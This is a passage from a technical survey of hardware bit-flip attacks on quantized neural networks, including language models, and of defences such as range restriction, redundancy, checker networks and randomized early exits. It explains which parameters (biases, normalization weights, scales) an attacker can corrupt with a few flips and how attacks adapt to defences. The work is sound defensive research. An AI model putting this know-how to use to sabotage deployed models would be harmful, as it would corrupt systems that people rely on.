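An 8-bit network usually adds up its products in a 32-bit integer and then converts the sum to eight bits for the next layer. If the scale covers outputs from 0 to 6, the conversion turns a sum of 400 into 6, because that is the largest value the 8-bit format can represent at that scale. Ranger would give the same result. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites an earlier finding that integer-only quantization protects against faults for this reason.

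*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* tested Ranger on six 8-bit convolutional networks under CoarseHammer, an attack that flips bits in the 32-bit biases. With Ranger added, the same flips had the same success rate on all six. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's bounds were identical to the minimum and maximum of the 8-bit range, so Ranger could not change any activations in those layers.

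The same study also tried stricter bounds, with a separate pair for each channel after every operation. The attack still reduced accuracy to chance in 96.8% to 100% of runs on five of the networks. Only ResNet-50 became noticeably more resistant, with the attack's success rate falling from 89.8% to 66.5%.

These networks failed even though their activations stayed within the normal range. A bias affects every output of its channel, so a flip in one of its high bits can hold the channel at the bound for every image. Suppose the channel normally outputs 6 when an image contains a certain texture and 0 when it doesn't. After the flip, it always outputs 6. Each value is within the normal range, but the channel's output no longer depends on the image. If a later neuron multiplies that output by 0.5, the neuron's sum is also 3 too high for every image without the texture.

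Setting out-of-range values to zero would do less harm here than saturating them, but it has to happen before the conversion to eight bits. After the conversion, sums of 400 and 6 are both stored as 6, so no check can tell them apart. Checking the 32-bit sums would catch the largest errors, though an attacker could respond by flipping a lower bit of the bias.

Flips in 8-bit weights are even less likely to cross a bound. Take a neuron that adds up 576 products, with inputs of similar size x and weights that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the products vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of

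$$\sqrt{576}\;\sigma x = 24\,\sigma x$$

Flipping the top bit of a weight in a layer whose largest weight is 4σ changes the sum by about 4σx, or one sixth of the sum's standard deviation. A bound taken from the maximum over thousands of images lies several standard deviations from the mean, so this change will almost never push the sum past it. Progressive bit search can do damage without extreme values by choosing flips whose modest errors push later layers in a harmful direction.

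Near the output, even a small error can change the prediction. If the scores for two classes are 5.1 and 4.8, adding 0.4 to the second makes it the higher score, though both remain within their normal range. Ranger doesn't bound the final layer because Chen and colleagues found that doing so was ineffective. Targeted attacks such as those of Rakin and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues flip bits mostly or only in that layer, and checks on earlier activations can't undo those flips.

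Range restriction should be more useful against attacks on floating-point networks. The most harmful flips in these networks make a weight enormous, and a check after that layer would catch most of the resulting out-of-range activations. If the check saturates these activations, the damaged channel might still stay at its bound for many inputs, much as in the CoarseHammer test, so setting them to zero seems safer. The studies of Ranger, FT-ClipAct, range supervision and FitAct all used random faults, so measuring the benefit against attacks would require a progressive bit search on a floating-point network with the checks in place.

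In Geissler and colleagues' tests on AlexNet, about 2 in 10,000 of the weight flips that triggered no check still changed the answer for the image being classified. That rate is negligible for random faults, but it is weak evidence about whether an attacker could find harmful flips that trigger no check. A network with tens of millions of stored bits would have thousands of them, and an attacker who can compute gradients has a good way to look for them.

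Unlike saturation, zeroing also gives an attacker who knows about the defense a new way to cause errors. With a bound of 6, raising an activation from 5.9 to 6.1 makes the program replace it with 0, so a change of 0.2 becomes an error of 5.9. Tight bounds like FitAct's create more of these opportunities, because more neurons normally operate close to their limit.

An attacker can also target the bounds if they are stored in the same memory as the weights. In 32-bit floating point, the top exponent bit of 6 is 1, and flipping it changes a bound of 6 to about 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸. Every positive activation in the layer would then exceed the bound, and the program would replace it with zero or a value close to zero, so a single flip would destroy the network's output. With one pair of bounds per layer, there are so few bounds that storing several copies or checking them regularly would take very little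 memory and time. FitAct has one bound for every neuron, so protecting them takes more memory and time, but a flip in one bound affects only that neuron.

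## Copies, checker networks and wider layers

Limiting weights and activations makes an error smaller. Triple modular redundancy can remove the error completely by running three copies of a part and taking the majority result. It works very well against random faults but much less well against faults an attacker chooses. Because three copies take about three times the computation, some designs copy only the parts that matter most, or use a smaller checker to verify the network's answers.

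### Majority voting

Suppose each copy fails independently with probability p. The majority fails when two or three copies do:

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If a single copy fails with probability p = 0.01, the majority fails with probability P of about 0.0003, which is 34 times lower. The gain shrinks as faults become more common. At p = 0.1, the majority fails 2.8% of the time, only 3.6 times less often than a single copy.

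The benefit of storing copies also depends on whether the program votes on their bits or on the networks' final answers. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 93 million stored bits has about 93 wrong bits per copy. If the program stores three sets of weights and votes on every bit, the expected number of wrong bits falls to 0.0003. Even at a rate of 10⁻³, where each copy has 93,000 wrong bits, only about 280 remain after the vote. Voting on the final answers would be useless at that rate if the errors had ruined all three copies.

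An attacker can flip the same bits in more than one copy, so the errors aren't independent. Rakin and colleagues' untargeted attack needed 13 flips to ruin the 8-bit ResNet-18. If the attacker makes the same 13 flips in two of three copies, a vote on the weights returns the wrong value for each affected weight. Those 26 flips also defeat a vote on final answers, because the two damaged copies give identical wrong answers. Triplication therefore at best doubles the number of flips needed, which is about what piecewise clustering achieved against untargeted attacks without extra memory.

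Three separately trained networks would not share the same vulnerable bits, but an attacker could choose a target class, run one search on each of two networks, and push both toward that class.

Triplication helps more if the attacker can reach only some of the bits. Suppose 1% of the bits in each copy are within reach, independently of one another. The attacker can then choose among about 930,000 bits in an unprotected ResNet-18, but by the formula above, only about 28,000 bits are within reach in at least two of the three copies. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many of the remaining bits would do nearly as much damage as the attacker's first choices.

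None of this applies if the three copies of the computation read the same stored weights. A flipped bit in those weights affects all three calculations, so they produce the same wrong result and voting can't detect the error. This arrangement protects against faults in the arithmetic circuits but not against a bit-flip attack on the weights.

Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) estimate in *FAT* that full triplication adds more than 200% to both computation and memory, because the voter also adds some overhead. Copying small tensors such as biases in full adds little, but for everything else the overhead is a strong reason to copy selectively.

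### Copying only the critical channels

In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) triplicate only the channels whose worst-case failure lowers accuracy by more than an accepted amount. To find these channels, they fix all of one channel's outputs at a single value and measure accuracy on the full set of 10,000 test images. They repeat this for every channel and every value its outputs can take.

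They applied this to a CIFAR-10 classifier with binary weights and activations, which had a clean accuracy of 79.22%. Fixing the worst single channel reduced accuracy to 73.01%, while fixing some others raised it slightly. The last column of the table is an estimate, based on the layer sizes, of the memory that two extra copies of the chosen weights would need.

| Accepted loss from one failed channel | Channels to triplicate, of 1,920 | Extra computation | Extra weight memory |
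|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 70 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 point | 221 | 130% | 22% |
| 0.5 points | 386 | 173% | 43% |

Triplicating fewer than 4% of the channels increases computation by half because the critical channels are in the early convolutional layers. These layers reuse a small number of weights at many positions in the image, so they account for most of the computation but little of the memory. To protect against flipped weights, it may be enough to store three copies of the critical weights, vote on them as they are read, and do the arithmetic once, which would take less computation.

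The ranking may not suit bit-flip attacks, though. A flipped weight changes a channel's output by an amount that depends on the input, and it usually disturbs the output much less than holding the whole channel at one value does. Nothing in the hidden fully connected layers ranked as worth copying, and the ranking didn't cover the output layer, where targeted attacks make most of their flips.

Testing channels one at a time also misses damaging combinations. When Gambardella and colleagues fixed channels 24 and 38 of the first layer at −1 together, accuracy fell by 12.4 points. Fixing any single channel at −1 lost at most 3.9 points, so no two individual losses add up to the combined loss. An attacker who searches progressively can find such combinations, because each step starts from the already damaged network.

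A ranking is also valid for only one trained network. When Zahid and colleagues trained the same binary architecture again by ordinary methods, clean accuracy rose to 84.57%, but one failed channel could now reduce it to 50.83%.

Their fault-aware training makes the network depend less on individual channels. Each training step picks channels at random and replaces their outputs with one of the allowed values. In a binary network with a total fault probability of 5%, each channel has a 2.5% chance of being stuck at −1 and the same chance of being stuck at +1. The stuck outputs pass no gradient back, so the rest of the network learns to classify without them. Fewer channels then exceed the accepted loss and need copying. Zahid and colleagues report that systems combining this training with redundancy reached a higher worst-case accuracy with less hardware. They trained for failed channels,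 so it is not yet known how many more weight flips chosen by an attacker such a network would withstand.

### Duplicated feature maps

Two copies are enough to detect an error, though not to correct it. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, duplicate the filters that produce the most vulnerable feature maps and compare each pair of maps. A mismatch triggers a response elsewhere in the system. The next layer can start before the comparison finishes, so the check need not delay the network much.

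They estimate a map's vulnerability as a product:

$$V_{\text{map}} = P(\text{a fault starts in the map}) \times P(\text{it changes the answer})$$

The first factor is the map's share of the network's multiplications. The second is how often the network misclassifies the image when errors are injected into the map. Misclassifications are rare, so measuring this takes many trials. For ResNet-50, measuring the average change in the loss instead gave a comparable ranking about ten times faster, because even an error that leaves the answer unchanged provides some information.

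Across the networks Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 30% of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs on average. Duplicating those maps would leave 24% of the corruptions undetected, roughly a fourfold reduction. For SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, 30% more computation gave a tenfold reduction. Duplicating a whole network doubles the computation, which companies sometimes accept. The researchers cite Tesla's self-driving computer, which has two complete chips.

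These results are for brief faults in the arithmetic, and Mahmoud and colleagues assume that other protection covers the stored weights. If both copies of a map came from the same stored filter, a flip in that filter would change them equally and the comparison would not detect the error. Storing the filter twice would let the comparison catch random faults, but an attacker could still make the same flip in both copies or choose a filter that has no duplicate.

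### How concentrated the damage is

Selective protection works best if a small part of the network accounts for nearly all the possible damage. *SANAI*, which protects weights with error-correcting codes instead of copies, depends on the same assumption. It scores each weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by the estimated damage from attacking it, and attributes the damage to the top 1%.

The protected part is much larger than 1%, however, because *SANAI* protects the 14 layers that contain the top weights, and those layers hold 24.8% of the network. At a bit error rate of 6%, this kept accuracy at 95.0%, compared with 15.0% without protection. The errors in this test fell only in the protected layers, so the test shows that errors there are enough to ruin the network but doesn't show whether errors elsewhere are harmless.

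A more informative test also put errors in the other layers. With about 19% of the weights protected, accuracy was still 89.3% at a bit error rate of 12%, so most of this network does seem to tolerate random errors. But by Rahaman and Bhunia's gradient measure, the top 1% of a ResNet-18's weights account for only about 20% of the total sensitivity, which leaves an attacker many other weights to target.

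When an attacker chooses which bits to flip, the results vary by network. With 10% of the weights protected, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 94.9% accuracy after 500 flips from progressive bit search. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet fell to 1.5% under the same kind of attack. The code repaired every error in the protected weights, but the flips in the other 90% still caused the drop. EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier, also fell to chance on CIFAR-10 with all its protected weights repaired. Compact networks may have fewer weights that can be corrupted without lowering accuracy.

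In the tests of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 76% to 100% of the flips landed on protected weights, so most of them were wasted. An attacker who knew which weights were protected would flip bits only in the unprotected ones.

How the designer ranks the weights can matter more than how many they protect. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, ranking weights by size and protecting 40% of them covered none of ten flips chosen by the AttentionBreaker method. Ranking layers by both weight size and gradient covered all ten with 10% of the weights protected. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, ten flips in one early layer raised the perplexity from 10.9 to about 65,000. Protecting 20% of the weights under the combined ranking missed that layer, but protecting 30% included it and fully repaired the damage.

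### Whether the attacker moves elsewhere

The best test of selective protection is to forbid flips in the protected weights and run the attack's search again. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Vulnerability varied greatly with how a model produces its actions. Models that output an action directly, as numbers or tokens, stopped completing simulated tasks after one to five chosen flips. Two flow-matching models, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps, needed about 100 and 300 flips. Random flips had little effect on either type. The refinement may dampen errors, but Gao and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The number of flips also depends on the attack's loss function. On one flow-matching model, the attack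 needed about 100 flips with the best loss function they tried and about 1,000 with another, and a better loss function might reduce the number further.

In all these models, most of the flips found by the search were in a few layers. In the direct models, these were mainly one early layer of the language model and the output head, so Gao and colleagues protected those first. In the table, a direct model counts as broken when its actions deviate by more than 0.5 on average, where a typical action size is 0.8.

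| Protected part | Share of weights | Flips needed after a new search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3 |
| Output head | 2.3% | 3 |
| Output head and layer 1 | 5.3% | 100 |
| Layers 0 to 5 | 20.6% | 100 |

Protecting the output head alone did not help, because the attack moved to layer 1 and still needed only three flips. Once both the output head and layer 1 were protected, the remaining weights were much less useful to the attacker. Protecting four times as many weights gave no further gain.

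In simulated tasks with the other direct model, protecting only layer 1 (3.1% of the weights) kept the success rate at 80% after three flips and 60% after 100, compared with 90% with no flips. The new search selected bits in layers 9, 19 and 23 instead. When a random 3% of the weights was protected, the success rate fell to 10% after three flips, so the choice of layer mattered.

Having to target other weights weakened the attack sharply in the direct models but only slightly in the flow-matching model. Gao and colleagues protected 14% of the part of the flow-matching model that generates actions, and the attack still succeeded with flips in the rest. Attackers therefore move to the next most damaging weights, and the value of selective protection depends on how much less damage flipping those weights does.

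The direct-model results probably overstate how well a real design would resist attack, for two reasons. The main attack computes its ranking once and ignores interactions between flips, so a search that updates the ranking after every flip might break the protected model with fewer than 100. The tests also assume that protected weights can't change, which triplication doesn't guarantee. If a designer stored layer 1 three times, an attacker could make the original three flips in two of the copies, so six flips would have the same effect as three did before. Reaching anything like 100 would require a check that catches matching flips, or memory that the attacker can't write to.

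### Smaller networks that check the answer

A checker network duplicates enough of the main network's function to detect a suspicious output, but not enough to replace it. DeepDyve, a design from 2020, uses a smaller network trained for the same task and compares the two networks' predictions. If they differ, the system runs the main network again.

The extra computation this arrangement needs depends on how often the networks disagree when no bits have been flipped. Suppose the main network is 95% accurate and the checker 90%. They will then disagree on between 5% and 15% of inputs. If the checker needs 5% of the main network's computation and every disagreement triggers a full second run, the total overhead is between 10% and 20%. A larger checker would disagree less often but need more computation for every input.

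As with range restriction, running the network again doesn't help against a flipped weight, so the system has to reload the weights from a clean copy or hand control to a simpler system.

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, use a checker that reads only the main network's class scores, not the image, and estimates whether the winning class is wrong. Intact networks produce characteristic patterns of scores. In one digit classifier, an image of a 7 normally gets its lowest score for "6". After a random bit flip, the network classified a 5 as a 7 but gave "6" one of its highest scores, which is unusual for a real 7.

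To train the checker, Cano-Páez and colleagues flip bits in simulation and record the scores. They label a set of scores as an error only if the flips made the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly before. The main network needs no changes or retraining. The checker can be very small, since it has one input per class and a single output. On ImageNet, a version with one hidden layer of 100 neurons would have about 100,000 weights, or 0.4% as many as ResNet-50.

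The checker detected single errors with over 90% accuracy in tests with five combinations of dataset and classifier. It may still raise many false alarms, because Cano-Páez and colleagues trained it on balanced data, while real faults are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of errors, wrongly flags 10% of good answers, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong because of a fault. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 999 good ones. Images that the intact network misclassifies may trigger more alarms, since the training data left them out.

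For an untargeted attack on stored weights, false alarms are less of a problem because the damage persists. With the same error rates, the checker would flag about 2 of every 20 answers from an intact network and about 18 of every 20 from a ruined one. An operator could tell the two apart within seconds on a busy system.

A targeted attack gives the operator much less evidence, since it affects only a few inputs. An attacker who knows about the checker could also add the checker's output to the attack's loss function and search for flips that produce the wrong class with an ordinary-looking pattern of scores. Nobody appears to have tried this against this checker. The attacker might instead target the checker's own weights, where a single flip near the output could make it always report "no error". The checker is small, so storing it in protected memory would take little space.

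Any clean copy used for recovery has to be stored where the attacker can't change it, and reloading takes time. An attacker who can repeat the flips could force repeated reloads and keep the system offline. Compression reduces the memory needed for spare copies. Cano-Páez and colleagues describe an earlier design that stores several compressed copies of each layer, votes on them and reconstructs the weights from the result. The reconstruction isn't exact, so the network loses some accuracy.

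### Wider layers

Widening a layer also adds redundant parts, but nothing compares their outputs or takes a majority vote. A neuron adds up all its inputs, including any error, so extra width can only dilute the error.

Doubling the width helped little in the ResNets that Bai and colleagues compared with clustered ones. The table gives the number of flips that five single-image attacks needed, as a multiple of the number needed for the ordinary network.

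| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| T-BFA | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Gradient descent | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Fault sneaking attack | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Trigger-pattern attack | 1.5 | 2.0 |

By simple arithmetic, doubling the width should give a 1.4- to 2-fold increase. The final layer then sums twice as many products. To keep the class scores the same size, each product has to shrink by a factor of 2 if they all have the same sign, or by √2 if they vary independently. If only the weights shrink, each flip has a smaller effect by the same factor. The CIFAR-10 results fit this range. Most of the ImageNet results are below it, perhaps because the largest weights, which determine the size of a flip, shrank less than the typical ones.

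Bai and colleagues also found that VGG needed far more flips than ResNet-18 on ImageNet (about 70 versus 7 with their own attack), and they suggest width as one reason. VGG's final layer has 4,096 inputs, eight times as many as ResNet-18's 512. At the rate they measured for the same attack on ResNet, those three doublings in width would raise the number of flips only about 1.5-fold, so most of the tenfold difference must come from other differences between the architectures.

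Widening a network adds many weights for a small gain in resistance. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights and multiplications. Quadrupling the channels of Rakin and colleagues' 8-bit ResNet-20 raised its flip count from 28 to 36 but took about 16 times as many weights. Storing three copies of the original weights would raise the count to 56 and use less than a fifth of the wider network's memory.

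Extra connections gave more protection in Forget and Rewire, which uses idle connections, and in two of RA-BNN's three CIFAR-10 networks, whose binary activations can absorb small errors. In an ordinary 8-bit network, higher clean accuracy is a better reason to widen the layers than protection against bit flips.

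## Biases, normalization weights and scales kept at high precision

Weights make up nearly all of a network's stored bits, and most of the designs so far protect only them. But quantized networks, including binary and ternary ones, also store a small number of biases, normalization weights and scales, usually with 32 bits each. A random flip in one of these values tends to do far more damage than one in a weight, so a design that leaves these values unprotected can be much weaker than it appears in tests.

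### Why these parameters keep 32 bits

An 8-bit layer adds up its products in a 32-bit integer, since the sum could overflow a smaller one. If the weights have the scale $s_w$ and the activations have the scale $s_x$, one unit of that integer is worth $s_w s_x$. The layer also adds a bias, a constant for each output channel. Storing the bias as an integer $q_b$ in the same units lets the computer add it directly:

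$$b = s_w s_x\, q_b$$

With input and weight scales of 0.01 and 0.05, one unit of the bias is worth 0.0005, so the network stores a bias of 0.3 as the integer 600. A signed eight-bit integer could represent biases only up to 0.0635. Larger units would let the bias fit in eight bits but round it more coarsely, and the rounding error would shift every output of the channel in the same direction. A network has so few biases that the extra bits take up little memory.

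In language models, the normalization weights, which multiply each channel after a normalization step, are also kept at high precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that the official files for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store them as 32-bit floats. Scales need precision because each one sets the size of all the weights in a layer, channel or block. The shared magnitude α in a binary layer is one such scale.

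### How one flip spreads

Flipping bit k of a bias shifts every output of its channel by $s_w s_x 2^k$. In the example above, if the outputs normally run from 0 to 6, flipping bit 15 raises the bias by 16.4, enough to hold nearly every output at 6. Flipping any of bits 16 to 30 has the same effect, and flipping bit 31 makes the bias so negative that ReLU returns 0 for every input. More than half of the 32 bits therefore disable the channel, so an attacker has little need to choose the bit carefully. By comparison, the worst flip in one of the layer's weights changes an output by 1.28 times the weight's input, which is often zero.

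Abumandour and colleagues measured the difference in six 8-bit convolutional networks. They flipped one random bit in each tensor (a stored array of parameters), recorded the squared change in the class scores, and averaged over 200 trials. This average was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the median bias tensor as for the median 8-bit tensor. In unsquared terms, a bias flip changed the scores about 8 to 110 times as much.

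In a ResNet-18 with 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the median flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points and changed 54% of the network's intermediate activations by more than a tenth. The median flip in an 8-bit tensor did not lower accuracy and changed 1% of the activations by that much.

### An attack that never reads the weights

Abumandour and colleagues used this finding to build CoarseHammer, an attack that flips random bits in the small high-precision tensors and requires knowing only the network's architecture. In the main test, they assumed ideal placement, meaning that every attempted flip succeeds. They allowed 32 flips in each of the six convolutional networks and 64 in each of four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

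Accuracy fell to chance in at least 89.8% of runs on every convolutional network and at least 81.5% on every language model. The median successful run needed 24 flips on the most resistant model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 2 to 4 on four of the convolutional networks. Progressive bit search, which reads the weights and computes gradients, needed 6 to 19 flips on those four networks, so choosing the right tensors evidently matters more here than choosing the right bits.

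Random flips across all the parameters left the median accuracy of five convolutional networks almost unchanged. The 8-bit tensors hold 90.3% to 99.8% of these networks' parameter bits, so random flips rarely reach a bias. This helps explain why quantized networks usually look safe in tests with random faults. The exception was DS-CNN, a tiny classifier of spoken commands that keeps 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit tensors. A third of the random runs reduced its accuracy to chance.

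Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't help, because the biases and normalization weights stay as they are.

| Network | Bits per weight | Clean accuracy | Runs that reached chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 6 | 80.0% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-8 | 4 | 78.9% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 6 | 82.4% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 81.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 6 | 63% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 4 | 62% | 96% |

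Changing the weights doesn't help much either. Abumandour and colleagues trained the convolutional networks for another 50 epochs while the attack flipped up to four bits per epoch. This training changed as many as 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, which would invalidate a list of flips computed beforehand, but four networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run. Training repaired some of the damage in the other two, but their mean accuracy still fell to 16.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.6% for ResNet-50.

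### Flips in a scale

Many quantized networks reconstruct a weight from its stored integer q as S(q − Z), where S is the scale and Z is a zero-point, an integer offset for weights that aren't centered on zero. Bacellar and colleagues analyze what happens when a whole layer shares both numbers:

$$y = S\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(q_i - Z)$$

A flip in one weight changes one term of this sum, while a flip in Z changes every term. If the layer has 576 equal inputs, the error is 576 times as large as for the same bit in a single weight. A flip in S multiplies the whole sum. An attacker can target Z and S deliberately, but random faults seldom hit them. In a layer with 36,864 8-bit weights, an 8-bit zero-point and a 32-bit scale, only about one stored bit in 7,400 belongs to Z or S.

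With a floating-point scale, the attacker can also choose how much to change the weights. The table shows some of the options for a scale of 0.01.

| Flipped bit | New scale | Effect on every weight in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 | Reverses its sign |
| Top exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | Multiplies it by 2¹²⁸ |
| Fourth-lowest exponent bit | 0.000039 | Divides it by 256 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 | Doubles it |
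| Top mantissa bit | 0.0139 | Increases it by 39% |

The large changes suit an untargeted attack, but the smaller ones look more useful for a targeted attack, which has to leave most of the model's answers unchanged.

*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents Flip-S, a targeted attack on vision transformers that searches for critical bits in the scales instead of attacking only the weights. The flips make the network misclassify images that contain a trigger pattern. On five architectures at two levels of quantization, 50 flips gave an attack success rate above 90% on every model, while earlier attacks typically stayed below 80%. Flip-S matched or exceeded the success rate of the best earlier method with 8 to 20 times fewer flips.

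An attacker who only wants to ruin the network may need just one bit flip. Gongye and Fei, in *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), flipped every bit of a small digit classifier's file in turn and ran each damaged version on a real accelerator chip. One flip in a scale could reduce accuracy to random guessing. About a fifth to a quarter of the bits caused serious failures when flipped, but that share includes crashes and frozen hardware, since the file also holds the chip's instructions.

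Scales may also explain an odd result for language models in the CoarseHammer study. Up to 64 random flips across all parameters reduced a model to chance in as many as 12.5% of runs. Biases and normalization weights make up less than 0.04% of the bits, too few to account for this. Flips in the 8-bit weights are also an unlikely cause, since Liu and Chen's undefended models failed in at most 3.4% of trials with around a million or more random flips in such weights.

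A common format in llama.cpp gives each block of 32 8-bit weights its own 16-bit floating-point scale. If the tested models used this format, nearly 6% of their bits belonged to scales, and about 21% of runs would have flipped the top exponent bit of at least one scale. Such a flip multiplies all 32 weights in the block by 65,536. These flips would occur at roughly the same rate as the failures, but nobody has checked whether they caused them.

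### What this means for weight-only designs

Many of the earlier flip counts assume that the attacker can't change these parameters. Abumandour and colleagues list weight reconstruction, DeepNcode and Forget and Rewire among the defenses that protect only weights. The designers of weight reconstruction argued that biases and normalization parameters were too small to hit precisely, but CoarseHammer works without precise targeting within a tensor. The tests in *Rotated Robustness* also left out scales and normalization weights. The search that Gao and colleagues used to test selective protection considered only the eight bits of each weight, so their results don't apply to an attacker who can flip bits in a scale.

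An attacker who can read the parameters can search both the quantized ones and those kept at high precision. *SBFA* (2025), a single-flip attack on 8-bit language models, covers floating-point biases and normalization weights as well as the 8-bit weights.

Binary networks have the same weakness, because they keep the sensitive tensors at high precision to avoid losing too much accuracy. If the weights of the six convolutional networks took one bit each instead of eight, the unchanged 32-bit tensors would go from 0.2–9.7% of the parameter bits to 1.6–46%, and a random fault would be much more likely to hit them. Nobody seems to have run CoarseHammer on a binary network, but an attacker who can reach its normalization parameters has little reason to flip the signs of hundreds of weights.

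### Protecting the small tensors

Abumandour and colleagues found that range restriction made little difference against CoarseHammer. They also tested DeepDyve, which adds a checker network. With a checker half the size of the main network, DeepDyve flagged 9% of inputs before the attack and more than 96% after 20 flips in each network. It detected the damage but couldn't correct it, because it only reran the damaged main network.

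Such a clear alarm would be useful if the system responded by reloading the parameters from a clean copy that the attacker can't reach. Reloading should be quick, because the normalization weights and attention biases of Llama-3.2-3B take up at most about 1.3 megabytes.

The remaining remedies are untested against this attack. The most direct is to keep the small tensors in the processor's own memory, where CoarseHammer's flips can't reach them. They should fit, since DS-CNN's 32-bit tensors take up only about 2.4 kilobytes. Rakin and colleagues already assumed in their targeted attack that biases and normalization parameters were on the chip, but widely used frameworks load them into ordinary memory with the weights. Attackers can also cause faults in on-chip memory, but they need other methods to do so.

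A narrower format would limit how far a flip can move a bias. The bias of 600 in the earlier example needs only 11 bits, including the sign. If every bias in the layer fits into 12 bits, dropping the unused upper bits loses no accuracy and reduces the largest change a single flip can cause from about a million to 1.02. A change of 1.02 would still shift every output of a channel whose outputs range from 0 to 6. A 16-bit format would be too wide, because flipping the top bit would change the bias by 16.4 and disable the channel. Checking each bias against a stored limit before using it would have much the same effect as narrowing the format, as long as the limit stayed intact.

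Storing a scale as an 8-bit integer instead of a floating-point number prevents a bit flip from multiplying it by 2¹²⁸, but flipping the top bit of the integer 5 still turns it into −123, about 25 times as large in magnitude. Gongye and Fei found that a flip in the most significant bit could seriously reduce accuracy in either format. They also mention an earlier suggestion to limit the range of the scales during training.

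Storing three copies and voting on each bit looks promising, because it needs little memory and CoarseHammer chooses its bits at random. For the six convolutional networks, two extra copies of the 32-bit tensors would add about 0.4% to 19% to the parameter memory. For the language models, the increase would be less than 0.1%. With B bits per copy and N random flips across all three, the expected number of wrong bits after the vote is about

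$$\frac{N^2}{3B}$$

DS-CNN has roughly 19,000 such bits, so corrupting three bits despite the vote would take around 400 random flips instead of three. Regularly rewriting outvoted bits would make this even harder by preventing flips from accumulating. An attacker who can choose exact bits would still need only six flips.

Those memory figures leave out the scales. The memory needed to protect them depends on how many weights share each scale. With a 32-bit scale for every 4,096 8-bit weights, two extra copies of the scales add about 0.2% to the memory. With a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, they add about 12%. When fewer weights share a scale, a flip in that scale damages fewer weights, but there are many more scales to protect.

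## Early exits chosen at random

All the designs so far run every input through the same layers, so an attacker can expect a flipped bit to be used in computing every answer. A multi-exit network instead has small classifiers attached to intermediate layers and returns the first answer that is confident enough, so flips in layers after that exit don't affect the answer. If the program also chooses the available exits at random, the attacker can't know in advance which layers an input will reach.

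### Stopping at the first confident answer

Researchers originally added early exits to save time. An intermediate layer can classify many easy inputs correctly. Running those inputs through the remaining layers wastes computation and occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) calls this overthinking and adds internal classifiers to ordinary pretrained networks while preserving their performance.

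Each exit turns the features at its layer into a probability for every class. The usual measure of confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the network stops at exit i if

$$\max_c\, p_i(c) > \tau$$

With a threshold τ of 0.95, an image continues past an exit that gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 and stops at a later exit that gives it 0.97. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (2020) also describes a rule that uses a separate threshold at each exit for entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability.

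Targeted attacks often change only the final layer. An image that leaves earlier never reaches it, so the attack fails on that image.

Fixed exits are much less effective against an attacker who knows about them. The same image always leaves at the same exit, and anyone with a copy of the network can record which exits are used most. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 75% of images left a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 through just three exits. An attacker who corrupted those three could control most of the network's answers.

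### How Aegis draws its exits

Aegis starts from a trained network and attaches an exit to each internal layer. An exit consists of one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. Because training adjusts only the exits, it is 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the base model.

For each input, the program draws q candidates at random from all the exits, including the network's final layer. It runs the network up to the shallowest candidate and returns that exit's answer if its confidence passes the threshold. Otherwise it continues to the next candidate. If no candidate passes the threshold, it returns the deepest one's answer.

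Suppose the program draws exits 2, 4 and 5, with a confidence threshold of 0.95. Exit 2 reaches a confidence of 0.70, so the network continues. Exit 4 reaches 0.96, so the program returns that exit's answer. Exit 3 might have reached the threshold too, but the program didn't draw it. On the next run, the same image might leave through exit 3 or exit 6.

Wang and colleagues also train the exits on features from a damaged copy of the base model, in which they flipped the bits with the largest gradients, so that the exits learn to correct some of the damage. This lowered the success rate of ProFlip, one of the attacks they tested, by about 7 percentage points on average, or 9 when the attack took the defense into account.

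### A network with six exits

The analysis is simpler if we ignore confidence at first. If a network has six exits and the program draws three, there are 20 possible draws. Tampering that affects only the last three exits corrupts every candidate only when the program draws exits 4, 5 and 6. Tampering in the first layer affects all six exits, so it corrupts every candidate in all 20 draws.

Confidence then decides which candidate answers. If every exit is always confident, the shallowest candidate answers, and tampering in the last three affects 5% of answers. If no exit is ever confident, the deepest candidate answers, and the same tampering affects 95% of them. Between these extremes, suppose each exit passes the threshold independently with probability c. The affected share is then

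$$P = \frac{1}{20} + \frac{9}{20}(1-c) + \frac{9}{20}(1-c)^2$$

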